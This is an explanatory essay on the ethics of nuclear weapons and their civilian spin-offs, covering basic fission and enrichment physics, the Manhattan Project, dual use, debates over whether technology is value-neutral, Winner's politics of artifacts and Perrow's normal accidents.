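# Nuclear weapons and their civilian spin-offs: the ethics of technologies that are hard to justify

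## How nuclear weapons, engines and peaceful explosives are related

Nuclear weapons are explosives that take their energy from the nuclei of atoms rather than chemical reactions. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that, according to the US National Archives, aimed to make an atomic bomb before Germany did. Work begun for the bomb later contributed to nuclear reactors, which now drive submarines and generate electricity, and to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers set off for civilian purposes such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas.

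Ethicists have long disputed whether anyone should have built these technologies or should keep them now. Some argue that nuclear weapons are hard to justify, meaning that there is a presumption against building or keeping them and that their defenders bear a burden of proof they seldom meet. Some opponents answer that the weapons are only as dangerous as the people or the economic system in control of them. Others point to the civilian benefits. Judging these arguments requires a little physics and a few terms that people in the debate tend to blur.

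### Fission, fusion and the materials

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, so every uranium atom has 92. The number of neutrons can vary, and physicists call the variants isotopes. Uranium-238 makes up over 99 percent of natural uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters most here, has three fewer neutrons and makes up about 0.7 percent.

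Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission*. In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, which splits into lighter fragments and releases energy and usually two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

What happens next depends on how many of the new neutrons cause another fission. Physicists write this number as *k*, the reproduction factor. A population of *N* neutrons becomes *N* × *kⁿ* after *n* generations, so the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1, runs steadily when *k* equals 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Reactor operators hold *k* at 1, or raise it slightly above 1 while they increase power. Weapon designers want it as high as possible for an instant. If every fission set off exactly two more,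 about eighty generations would split all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. That would take less than a millionth of a second and release about as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT. A real bomb wastes much of its material because the explosion blows the uranium apart before the reaction can finish.

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons, or the equivalent of thousands of tons of TNT. The US Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* classes yields under 1 kiloton as very low and yields over 500 kilotons as very high.

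A power reactor uses the same process as a slow source of heat. The fragments of each split nucleus collide with the atoms around them and heat the fuel, and that heat makes steam to drive a generator. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, a typical reactor holds around 60 tons of uranium, of which only about three tons are uranium-235. That dilution, the spacing of the fuel rods and the operators' ability to block neutrons all limit the reaction. Bomb makers instead start with concentrated material in an amount or shape that cannot sustain a chain reaction, then very suddenly make it able to. They either drive separate pieces together (a gun assembly) or squeeze a single piece with conventional explosives (an implosion).

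Enrichment means concentrating uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes the usual method in *What is Uranium?* (2023). Uranium is turned into a gas and spun in centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts to the walls. Most commercial reactors run on fuel with less than 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched at 20 percent or more and weapons-grade at 90 percent or more.

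These percentages give a misleading idea of the effort involved. Natural uranium containing 60 atoms of uranium-235 has about 8,300 atoms in all. Enriching it to 5 percent, the level of power-station fuel, cuts the total to 1,200. At 60 percent the total is 100, and at 90 percent it is 67. Most of the sorting is therefore done before the uranium is any use in a bomb, which is why Iran's stock worries other governments. WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (June 2026) put that stock at an estimated 441 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. An expert quoted there said that a crude weapon was possible even at that level, and that the step to 90 percent was relatively easy.

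A bomb can also be made from plutonium. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction, but when it absorbs a neutron inside a reactor it changes, in a few steps, into plutonium-239, which can. Chemists can then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Both production reactors and power reactors make plutonium, and the Department of Defense's definitions separate them by purpose. A production reactor is designed to make plutonium for weapons, though most also generate usable electricity. A power reactor generates electricity, and its plutonium is not intended for weapons.

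In fusion, the opposite of fission, light nuclei join into a heavier one and release energy. This needs enormous heat, which in a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, comes from a fission explosion. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy isotopes of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and hardly occurs in nature, so reactors make it by bombarding lithium with neutrons. Half of any stock decays in about twelve years. A state that relies on tritium in its warheads must therefore keep replacing it, and so needs access to a reactor long after it has built the bombs.

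A nuclear explosion also throws up radioactive debris, called fallout, that later comes down. A blast above ground can send it as high as 50 miles, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Weapons Testing*. Heavy particles land near the site, while the finest can circle the world for years. Some of the radioactive substances in the debris fade within minutes, but iodine-131 takes eight days to lose half its radioactivity, and caesium-137 takes about thirty years.

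### What grew out of the wartime project

The first reactor was a step towards the bomb. On 2 December 1942 a team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi finished testing a pile of graphite bricks and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It had no shielding or cooling. Rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, controlled the reaction, and one scientist stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod. The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* reports that the pile reached half a watt and ran for 28 minutes, with a reproduction factor of 1.0006. At that factor, the number of neutrons takes more than a thousand generations to double.

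Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, later called this the most important scientific event in the development of atomic power. Leo Szilard, a physicist who was in the room, told Fermi that it would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind".

The weapons branch followed directly from the Chicago pile, which led within months to a larger reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the National Park Service, the Oak Ridge reactor was the basis for the large plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The United States exploded its first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

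Reactors for propulsion and power came next. The American submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, and the first nuclear power stations opened around the same time. American engineers also worked on reactors for rockets.

Civilian explosives were the last branch to appear. The United States began Project Plowshare, its programme for peaceful explosions, in 1957, and the Soviet Union set off the first explosion of its own, larger programme in 1965. Weapons and civilian experiments overlapped. *Above-Ground Nuclear Blasts*, an archived EPA page, lists weapons testing, crater-digging trials and rocket engine research among the reasons for open-air detonations.

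Nuclear engines and peaceful nuclear explosives are related to the bomb in very different ways. A submarine's reactor and a warhead may both use highly enriched uranium, but they are different machines, and neither can do the other's job. A peaceful nuclear explosive does the same thing as a warhead, but underground and for a different purpose. The states that negotiated the 1963 test ban recognised this. Their treaty, as the EPA summarises it, bans both weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space and under water, with no exception for explosions described as peaceful.

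### Dual use and its reverse

Technology with both civilian and military uses is usually called *dual use*. According to *Creative Uses of IT* by Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, the term comes from export control law, and the concern behind it became prominent in the 1950s with nuclear energy and atomic weapons. Its meaning has stayed loose, and a definition that counted every possible misuse would cover almost everything, including kitchen scissors.

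In *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, the philosopher John Forge (2009) distinguishes three kinds of item. Research is the work of finding out how to do something, technology is the resulting know-how, such as plans and designs, and artefacts are the things people make with it. Under his definition, an item of any kind is dual use if weapons are not its main or intended purpose, but there is a high enough *risk* that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough *threat* that somebody will put it into an improvised one.

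So whether something is dual use depends on time and place. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser, but Australia and Saudi Arabia restrict its supply because it is also used in home-made bombs. Forge remarks that scissors are dual use between an airport's security screen and the baggage hall. Forge prefers to speak of risk when discussing nuclear technology. States seldom threaten to use nuclear weapons, but there is a real chance that some government will use civilian know-how to build a bomb, and that is enough to make the relevant parts of nuclear physics dual use.

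Forge's definition of dual use applies to things with a good or harmless first purpose and a bad second one. Forge mentions the opposite case, where the first purpose is bad and a later one good, in one sentence and sets it aside as "a kind of reverse dual use". That phrase fits the wartime project and what came of it better than plain dual use does, because the explosive came first and the proposals to dig harbours with it came later.

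It also means one technology can carry both labels. Industrial uranium enrichment began as part of the effort to build a bomb, so its use for power-station fuel is reverse dual use. An enrichment plant built today purely to fuel power stations is dual-use in the ordinary sense, because a later government might use it to enrich uranium for weapons.

Forge counts every innovation in weapons as a "bad" use, even for national defence, but admits to assuming this without argument in the paper (Forge argues for it elsewhere). Someone who thinks the Manhattan Project was a justified response to the danger of a German bomb would see two acceptable purposes, one after the other, and no reversal. It is safer to use the term only to describe the order of events, with the weapon first and the civilian use later, and to leave open how bad the weapon was.

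A related word is *spin-off*, a civilian product or technique that came out of military work. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) gives nuclear energy as the best-known example. The term overlaps with *reverse dual use* but has a different emphasis. A power station is a spin-off because people adapted wartime reactor knowledge into something new, whereas a peaceful explosion reuses the weapon itself, which makes it the purest case of reverse dual use.

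Riebe and colleagues point out the main limit of Forge's definition: it covers only weapons, so it leaves out technologies that could do great harm in other ways. This is a large omission for nuclear power, since a reactor accident can happen without a weapon or any intent to harm. The European Union's export regulation, as Hähnel quotes it, covers any item that can serve both civil and military purposes, including anything that has non-explosive uses and could also help to make a nuclear explosive. It applies regardless of which use came first. That is sensible for customs officers, who have to think about where a shipment might end up, but it is no help with the moral question of whether a technology's origins matter.

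Hähnel asks what makes an item dual-use. On what Hähnel calls the determinist view, some things are prone to misuse because of what they are. Intentionalists think dual use depends on the user's intentions, so almost anything can become a weapon if somebody decides to use it as one. Hähnel favours a social contextualist view, which combines both and adds the relations between the people, firms and states that exchange the item. Hähnel gives nuclear material as an example of something that poses a direct danger even if it never falls into the wrong hands, which is difficult for a pure intentionalist to explain.

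### Origin, uses and the thing itself

People who object to nuclear technology often make several complaints at once. They say that it came out of a project to build a weapon of mass killing, that people have done terrible things with it or may yet do so, and that the technology itself is dangerous or wrong to have, whatever its history and whoever holds it.

A technology can have a military origin, be open to misuse or be dangerous in itself, and none of these implies the others. Manhattan Project scientists first made americium in 1944, and many household smoke detectors now use a little of it to save lives. Fertiliser can be used to kill people, but that doesn't make it wrong to produce. Spent reactor fuel is dangerous even if no one misuses it, and even in a country that never wanted a bomb.

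The objection to the weapon itself also has two parts, that it is dangerous and that it is wrong. Danger depends on how likely a harm is and how large. The Department of Defense accepts that a warhead can be dangerous when nobody means to fire it. Its handbook describes safety features that reduce the chance of an unintended detonation to one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in abnormal ones, such as an accident. Nobody would need these features if all the danger came from the user's intentions, but careful engineering has also made the danger much smaller. Calling the weapon wrong in itself goes further, because it means that building or keeping one is wrong even if it never goes off. Many people think nuclear weapons are dangerous but not wrong in themselves.

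Both sides can agree on much of the history, including that the bomb came first and that its use in 1945 killed people on a vast scale. They disagree about whether a technology can be good or bad apart from its uses. Some say it cannot, so the blame for nuclear danger falls wholly on governments, armies or the economic order behind them. Others say that a few technologies, above all nuclear weapons, would be a menace under any government and any economy.

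Peaceful nuclear explosions help show why a person objects to nuclear explosives. Someone who objects only to the intent to kill could see the same device buried under a gas field as an unusually powerful drilling tool, and question only its cost and safety. Someone who also objects to the device itself, its fallout, or the knowledge and material a state needs to make it would still have those objections when the purpose is peaceful.

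## The view that users or economic systems, not technologies, are to blame

According to the neutrality thesis, a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only what people do with it deserves praise or blame. The usual example is a knife, which can be used to kill an innocent person or to peel an orange for a hungry one. Most academic philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but engineers and the general public often take it for granted. Some Marxists also don't blame machines, but they think individual choices explain little. They blame the economic system that determines who owns the machines and what the owners want from them.

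A neutralist and a Marxist could agree that a nuclear weapon is only as dangerous as whoever controls it, but they would agree on little else. The neutralist would look for responsible people to hold it, while the Marxist would want to change who owns industry.

### Pitt's case for neutrality

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of the thesis that technology is value-neutral in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) reconstructs the core of Pitt's argument as two premises: if artifacts contain values in any interesting sense, we must be able to find those values by examining the artifacts, and we can't find them. The conclusion is that either the values aren't there, or "this artifact has values" is a roundabout way of saying that its makers had some.

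Pitt's example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The New York planner Robert Moses allegedly made them low to keep buses from bringing poor and black passengers to the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt asks critics to point to the racism on the blueprint. They can point to the bridges' height, but it is one measurement among many. Moses may well have been a racist, but Pitt attributes the racism to him rather than to the bridges.

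Much depends here on Pitt's definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that moves them to act. On this account, a bridge has no values because it can't endorse anything. Miller objects that this comes close to settling the question by definition, and Costa and Andrade (2024) make the same objection at greater length in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*.

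Pitt also has an argument that depends less on the definition. Many people make decisions in producing any artifact, each for their own reasons, and its users have their own reasons too. Some people see the F-16 fighter jet as a machine for killing, while others admire its engineering or envy its cruising speed. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one of these as *the* value of the aeroplane. Pitt relies more on this point than on the stronger claim that objects cannot hold values at all.

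The view that users, not technologies, are to blame can easily be applied to a warhead. Its drawings give masses, shapes and timings, in which a general may see a deterrent, a machinist a steady job, and an engineer a quick way to dig a harbour. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first bombs, spoke of problems that were "technically sweet". Philip Ball, in *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, thinks the belief that technology is neutral suits scientists who want to work on such problems, because it lets them avoid thinking about the ethics.

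Pitt accuses people who blame the machine of dodging their own responsibility. Wayne Iba's *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* (2014) similarly argues that human conduct is always the proper target of criticism. Miller replies that people can also dodge responsibility by calling their tools neutral, as arms dealers do. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal that he had dealt only with technical matters, but later admitted to having exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their work.

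Pitt's thesis concerns moral value, so it implies nothing about danger. People who say that a weapon is only as dangerous as its users are adding a factual prediction that the danger of the same weapon will vary with who holds it, and will fall to almost nothing if those people are good enough.

"Good" holders must be careful as well as well-meaning, because accidents can happen without malice. The same goes for anyone who inherits, steals or copies the device. That could be many people, because military hardware lasts. Miller notes that in 2016 computers from the 1970s, running on 8-inch floppy disks, still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

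### Atoms for Peace

The best-known attempt to put nuclear weapons into better hands came from US President Eisenhower. His *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, frankly described how destructive the weapons had become. In the Nuclear Museum's text of the speech, he then argues that it is not enough to take the weapon away from soldiers, and that it must go to people able to remove its "military casing" and put what is inside to peaceful work.

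According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear states give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them with other countries for use in fields such as agriculture and medicine. The IAEA grew out of this idea.

Eisenhower's argument works well for the nuclear material. An atom of uranium-235 is the same in a warhead and in a fuel rod, and bomb uranium can be diluted into reactor fuel. Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, Russia diluted 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and American power stations burned the resulting fuel over the next two decades.

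In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower called for the bomb to be taken from soldiers and given to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace." But the casing is the least important part of a bomb. A uranium bomb works because the uranium is enriched and brought together fast enough to explode. Undoing those things dismantles the weapon and leaves the metal, which shows that the metal was neutral but not that the weapon was. Nor did the military give up its bombs. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads at the end of 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

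### Marx on machinery

A Marxist would fault Eisenhower for focusing on who holds the technology rather than on the economic system in which it is used. In the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx discussed the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. He remarked that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and to attack the use instead of the machine.

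Marx supports this view by arguing that machinery considered alone shortens the working day, lightens the work and makes the producers richer, but in the hands of capital it lengthens the day, speeds up the work and makes the producers poor.

Marx's view sounds like the neutrality thesis, but he ridicules a complacent form of it. He says the economists of his time could not imagine any use of machinery except the capitalist one, so they treated every critic of the factories as an enemy of progress. He compares them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, whom he imagines telling a jury that the knife was at fault for the cut throat and asking whether they mean to abolish knives. Elsewhere in *Capital*, Marx argues that the good or ill will of individual capitalists hardly matters, because competition forces them all to behave in much the same way. Kinder owners would therefore not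 solve the problem, and Marx's remedy is common ownership.

Marx was writing about looms and spinning machines. Any society needs cloth, so it is easy to picture the same mill under common ownership with a shorter working day. It is much harder to picture an equivalent for a bomb. Marx also says in the same chapter that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 purely to arm capital against workers' revolts. Their owners' purpose was built into the design of those machines. So a reader of Marx can consistently think that some devices would be useless to a decent society, and extending his point about looms to warheads requires a separate argument.

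### Profit and the arms race

Later writers asked who gains from weapons. Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, argued in 1913 that militarism gives capital an ideal customer, since the state gathers many small sums in taxes and spends them in large, reliable orders. In *Monopoly Capital* (1966), the American economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued that big corporations generate more surplus than they can profitably invest, and that military spending absorbs this surplus without competing with private business.

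Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument is that arms firms earn money by selling new systems, whether or not anybody fires them. A missile that sits in its silo for decades brings in no new orders unless somebody can show that it is out of date. So the firms lobby, hire retired officers and spread subcontracts across many electoral districts. Each new weapon alarms the rival state, which builds something in reply, and that reply justifies the next order. On this account, removing the profit would remove what drives the arms race.

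Good evidence supports parts of this view. In 1961, shortly before leaving office, Eisenhower warned Americans about the influence of what he called the military-industrial complex. In the preceding years Air Force officers, politicians and missile makers had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. The pattern of spending also largely fits the argument. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study edited by Stephen Schwartz for the Brookings Institution, estimated that more than half of American spending on nuclear weapons went on deploying them, which includes the bombers, missiles and submarines that private firms sold, and under a tenth went on building the explosives.

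Profit helps to explain why the American arsenal grew so large and changed so often, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the bomb exists. The American government started the Manhattan Project out of fear of Germany. The chemical company Du Pont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar, partly because a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had given it a reputation as a "merchant of death". The government owned the main warhead factories even where companies ran them. Several states with very different economies later built the bomb, including the Soviet Union, which had no private arms firms.

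### The Soviet claim of 1949

If the economic order is the source of the danger, the same device should be safe, or much safer, under common ownership. Nobody would profit from building more weapons, so we would expect a socialist state to build few, give them up readily and use the technology for production. This is a bolder prediction than the neutralist's, because it does not require the rulers to be especially good people.

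In November 1949, Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, told the United Nations that his country, which had tested its first bomb that August, was already using atomic energy for its domestic economy, to level mountains, change the course of rivers and water deserts. He said it was not using atomic energy to pile up bombs, though it would have as many as it needed. These projects were the missing counterpart to the loom, a productive use of nuclear explosions that a planned economy could take on.

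It was also untrue, because the only nuclear device the Soviet Union had exploded was a weapon, which its designers had copied closely from the American plutonium bomb with the help of spies. The first Soviet peaceful explosion came more than fifteen years later, and the country went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

A defender can say that the Soviet Union armed itself because hostile capitalist states surrounded it, so its record doesn't show what a wholly socialist world would do. This is a fair reply to a crude version of the prediction, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since only worldwide socialism could provide evidence against it. Pitt makes a similar complaint about people who blame capitalist enterprises for the world's troubles, whose thinking he likens to conspiracy theory. Costa and Andrade reply that ordinary economics explains plenty of corporate harm, such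 as pollution, without any conspiracy. They are right about pollution, but it is less clear that such good evidence supports the claim that warheads would be harmless without capitalism. In 1980, two left-wing critics, E. P. Thompson and Raymond Williams, argued over how far the weapons themselves had come to drive the arms race.

### What a warhead is for

Eisenhower and Vyshinsky both needed the bomb to have a peaceful use. A knife has hundreds of peaceful uses, and a reactor has several, including generating electricity, propulsion, research and producing medical isotopes, though it can also make plutonium for bombs. The owner of a warhead can only explode it or threaten to. Critics of the view that technology is neutral think this difference matters, and have tried to explain why.

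Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value when its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features to work well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The philosopher Eric Katz gives a grave example. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps had extra chambers to speed up the burning and no way of keeping one person's ashes apart from another's, a design no ordinary crematorium would want.

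Miller does not apply the test to nuclear weapons, but it may give different results for a warhead and for the explosive principle inside it. A warhead on a long-range missile has to be light enough for the missile to carry and shielded against the heat of re-entry, and it often has a fuse that sets it off high above a city, where the blast will do the most damage. None of these features would help to dig a canal, which would require an explosive that fits down a borehole and leaves little radioactivity behind. The finished warhead therefore seems to embody its purpose, while the explosive principle may not, since a sudden release of energy can move rock as well as destroy buildings. A power reactor is far from embodying the warhead's purpose.

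Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller gives poor reasons. Miller argues, for example, that values often go unnoticed, as when a city bench has dividers to stop homeless people lying down. Heyndels replies that values can be hard to find without being impossible to find, so this does not answer Pitt's demand. Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artifacts as mere physical objects. Explaining why a hammer is a bad hammer requires mentioning what hammers are for, not just listing its measurements. Historians can discover what a thing is for from documents and other evidence, much as biologists discover what a heart is for. For Heyndels, an object embodies a bad value if its purpose is wicked and people mostly use it for that purpose.

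Heyndels distinguishes the purpose of a technology's original designers from the purposes of its later users, and allows the technology's value to change if most later uses have the opposite value. This fits uranium enrichment, which was first developed for bombs and now mostly serves power stations. For warheads, the answer depends on what counts as a use. The United States exploded two in war, and nearly all the others have sat in silos, submarines and storerooms. If keeping them as a threat counts as a use, then deterrence is their main use, and their moral character depends on whether deterrence is justified.

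Costa and Andrade are more critical of this view. They distinguish an artifact's function from its uses. A chair is for sitting on, even though you can throw it at someone. They agree with Pitt that people can put any artifact to some good use, but argue that its function may still be bad. Their example is weapons of mass destruction, whose makers' only purpose was to destroy the enemy. They say that states need these weapons for deterrence only because threatening rivals already have them.

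That last step needs more support, since people need locks only because there are burglars, and nobody thinks worse of locks for it. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a lock keeps a burglar out without harming anyone, whereas a warhead deters only because it could kill a great many people.

Neutralists reply that nuclear explosives still have a range of uses, even if it is narrow. People have used them to dig craters and release gas, and some scientists have proposed using them to push an asteroid off course. This reply is hard to fault logically, but it defends very little. A person who uses a kitchen knife in the expected way makes dinner, whereas a government that fires a warhead in the expected way destroys a city. How easily an object lends itself to each use matters more than how many uses it has.

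Several critics have tried to argue that technology is not neutral without claiming that objects contain values. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, rejects neutrality but doubts that designed properties can embody values, and looks instead at the possibilities for action that artifacts offer people. Luciano Floridi argues in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) that designing any technology is a moral act. In an article for OEB Insights, Floridi argues that having both civilian and military uses does not make nuclear power neutral. He calls it "double-charged", with good and bad forces pulling on it at once, often unevenly. On this view, a power reactor and a warhead are both charged, the warhead very unevenly.

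A neutralist can also condemn the people who build a bomb, because building is an act and the builders can foresee how others will use the result. The dispute could therefore seem merely verbal, but Miller argues that the neutralist has a weaker reason for refusing to build it. If only uses count, engineers must weigh the expected good uses against the bad, and a large enough benefit could justify the work. Miller thinks some things should never be weighed this way. Slavery lowered prices, but nobody now counts that in its favour. Miller takes the same view of death camps, even in a far-fetched emergency where someone proposes them for zombies.

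Nuclear explosives are harder to classify than Miller's examples. The furnaces Katz describes had no respectable purpose at any stage, while many of the people who built the first atomic bomb believed they were preventing a German one. If the explosives are like the furnaces, the gas they freed or the reservoirs they dug do nothing to justify them, but if they are more like dynamite, their justification depends partly on how much those projects were worth.

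## The view that some technologies are dangerous under any economic system

Marx blamed capital for the harshness of factory life and thought that common ownership would cure it. Friedrich Engels, his friend and co-author, thought that part of the harshness would remain. In 1872, when some anarchists were calling for an end to all authority, Engels asked them in *On Authority* how they would run a cotton mill if the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the factories.

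Cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread, and a steam engine drives the machines. Everyone therefore has to start and stop together. The workers can vote on the hours or let a delegate set them, but then each of them has to obey. Engels suggested adapting Dante's inscription over the gate of hell for the factory door, to tell everyone who entered to leave their autonomy behind. Railways need similar discipline to prevent collisions, and on a ship in danger everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

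Engels was defending this discipline, and only wanted socialists to limit authority to what production makes unavoidable. His argument also implies that a change of ownership can alter who gives the orders and who benefits from the work, but not the need for someone to give orders.

### Winner's argument

A century later the American political theorist Langdon Winner used Engels's essay to ask whether technologies can be political in themselves. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. Many technologies are political only because of the design somebody chose. Winner's best-known example is Moses's low bridges, which Pitt discussed. Another is a Californian tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about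 600 in 1973. Nobody had planned this, and a smaller, cheaper machine might have had a different effect.

Winner's more controversial claim is that some technologies are "inherently political", so adopting one means adopting a particular form of political life. Winner distinguishes several versions of this claim.

Some people say that a technology *requires* certain social conditions, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, while others say only that it is *strongly compatible* with them. Advocates of solar energy, for example, say that it suits a democratic society because local communities can run it themselves, but they don't claim that it needs democracy.

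The other difference is where the conditions apply. They may be internal to the technical system, like the discipline inside Engels's mill, or external to it, like the changes solar advocates hope for in society at large. Engels could be right about the mill however the surrounding town governed itself.

Winner calls the atom bomb the most obvious inherently political artifact. He thinks it is so lethal that any regime holding it must put it under a centralised and rigid chain of command. In the terms above, the bomb *requires* an authoritarian order *internally*. His claim about the rest of society is weaker. He warns that democratic states must try to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into public life, which implies that they could succeed.

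Even the internal claim needs some qualification, because a strict chain of command can work in different ways. American weapons have electronic locks that open only with a code from higher authority. The officers of a British missile submarine can fire without a code from London, so only naval discipline and the need for several people to cooperate prevent an unauthorised launch. But no government lets crews decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one that would.

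Winner's best example of an external effect is plutonium recycling. After reprocessing, factories make the plutonium into new fuel and lorries carry it between sites, so thieves have many chances to steal material that could be used in a bomb. Winner cites the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who predicted that governments would respond with background checks, wiretaps and informers, and that after a theft the case for "turning the country upside down" would seem overwhelming.

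Later experience partly supports this. A 1976 British law let the constables guarding atomic sites carry firearms, and French police escort plutonium shipments. But France has used recycled plutonium in its power stations since 1987 and still has independent courts and contested elections. Recycling seems to encourage secrecy and policing around the industry without requiring a police state. Ayres's prediction about the aftermath of a large theft remains untested.

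The distinction between "requires" and "is compatible with" can be too coarse here. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes a finer scale by Jenny Davis, on which a technology may demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow a behaviour. The table below uses a simplified version to place four nuclear technologies on Winner's grid. One of them, the hospital isotope source, is a sealed piece of radioactive material that doctors use to irradiate tumours.

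| Technology | Inside the technical system | In the surrounding society |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Demands a strict chain of command | Encourages secrecy and a powerful executive |
| Recycled plutonium fuel | Demands armed guards, vetted staff and exact accounting | Encourages police surveillance beyond the industry |
| Power reactor using fresh uranium | Demands trained operators and strict procedures | Encourages large utilities and a strong regulator, but allows public or private ownership |
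| Hospital isotope source | Demands a responsible keeper, a locked room and records | Allows almost any political order that can run a licensing office |

Winner would probably put the power reactor closer to the warhead, since he calls people "dead wrong" if they think better reactor design can remove nuclear power's social effects. But most of the evidence in his essay concerns plutonium. Unreprocessed spent fuel is much harder to steal, because for decades its radiation would kill anyone who handled it without heavy shielding. Soviet ministries, a French state company and American private firms have all run reactors, so it is difficult to say what political order a reactor needs.

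### From hierarchy to danger

Winner's argument about power does not show that some technologies are dangerous under any economic system, because a technology can need a strict hierarchy without being dangerous. Railways need one, and few people think that railways should not exist. A technology can also be dangerous because nobody is in charge of it. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died.

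The argument also risks being circular. Winner says that the bomb needs a strict chain of command *because* it is lethal, so the danger is a premise and can't also be the conclusion. A Marxist could accept everything Winner says about the bomb and reply that a socialist state would run a strict chain of command well.

A reply to this Marxist needs the further premise that a strict chain of command will not keep the danger low enough, whoever owns the industry. Two kinds of reason could support this premise. The chain of command may fail, so that a weapon goes off or a war starts when nobody in authority wanted it. Or the chain may work perfectly but carry out a disastrous decision that a government made under pressure to build more weapons or to use them first.

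### Perrow on accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that strict control will sometimes fail. Perrow (1999) argues in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because of two properties they share.

Interactive complexity means that small failures in separate parts can combine in ways the designers never thought of and the operators can't see. Tight coupling means that the process moves fast, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and nobody can pause it to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom turn into disasters. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can usually see what is going wrong. In a system with both properties, trouble can spread before anybody understands it.

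Perrow illustrates complexity with the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that was sailing up the Mississippi when it scraped over a wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later, firefighters opened a door just as some nearly empty gas bottles behind it blew up, and they wrongly concluded that the whole area was full of explosive gas. Each fault was minor or understandable, but they interacted in ways nobody had designed.

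Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He compares them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

Backups meant to prevent accidents also add parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Three Mile Island, the American power station whose reactor partly melted in 1979, had many backups. Perrow argues that better organisation runs into a conflict, because operators need to use their own judgement on the spot when a system is complex, but must instantly follow a central plan when it is tightly coupled. He concludes that "we could not find a way to have both".

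This bears directly on Winner's chain of command. Tight coupling calls for a rigid hierarchy, but the more rigid the hierarchy is, the less use it can make of someone who notices that the plan doesn't fit the situation. A junior officer could start a war by disobeying orders or by obeying a false warning. Perrow expects some people to respond to this kind of risk by proposing even more authoritarian organisations, which he regards as a less benign solution than better training or quality control.

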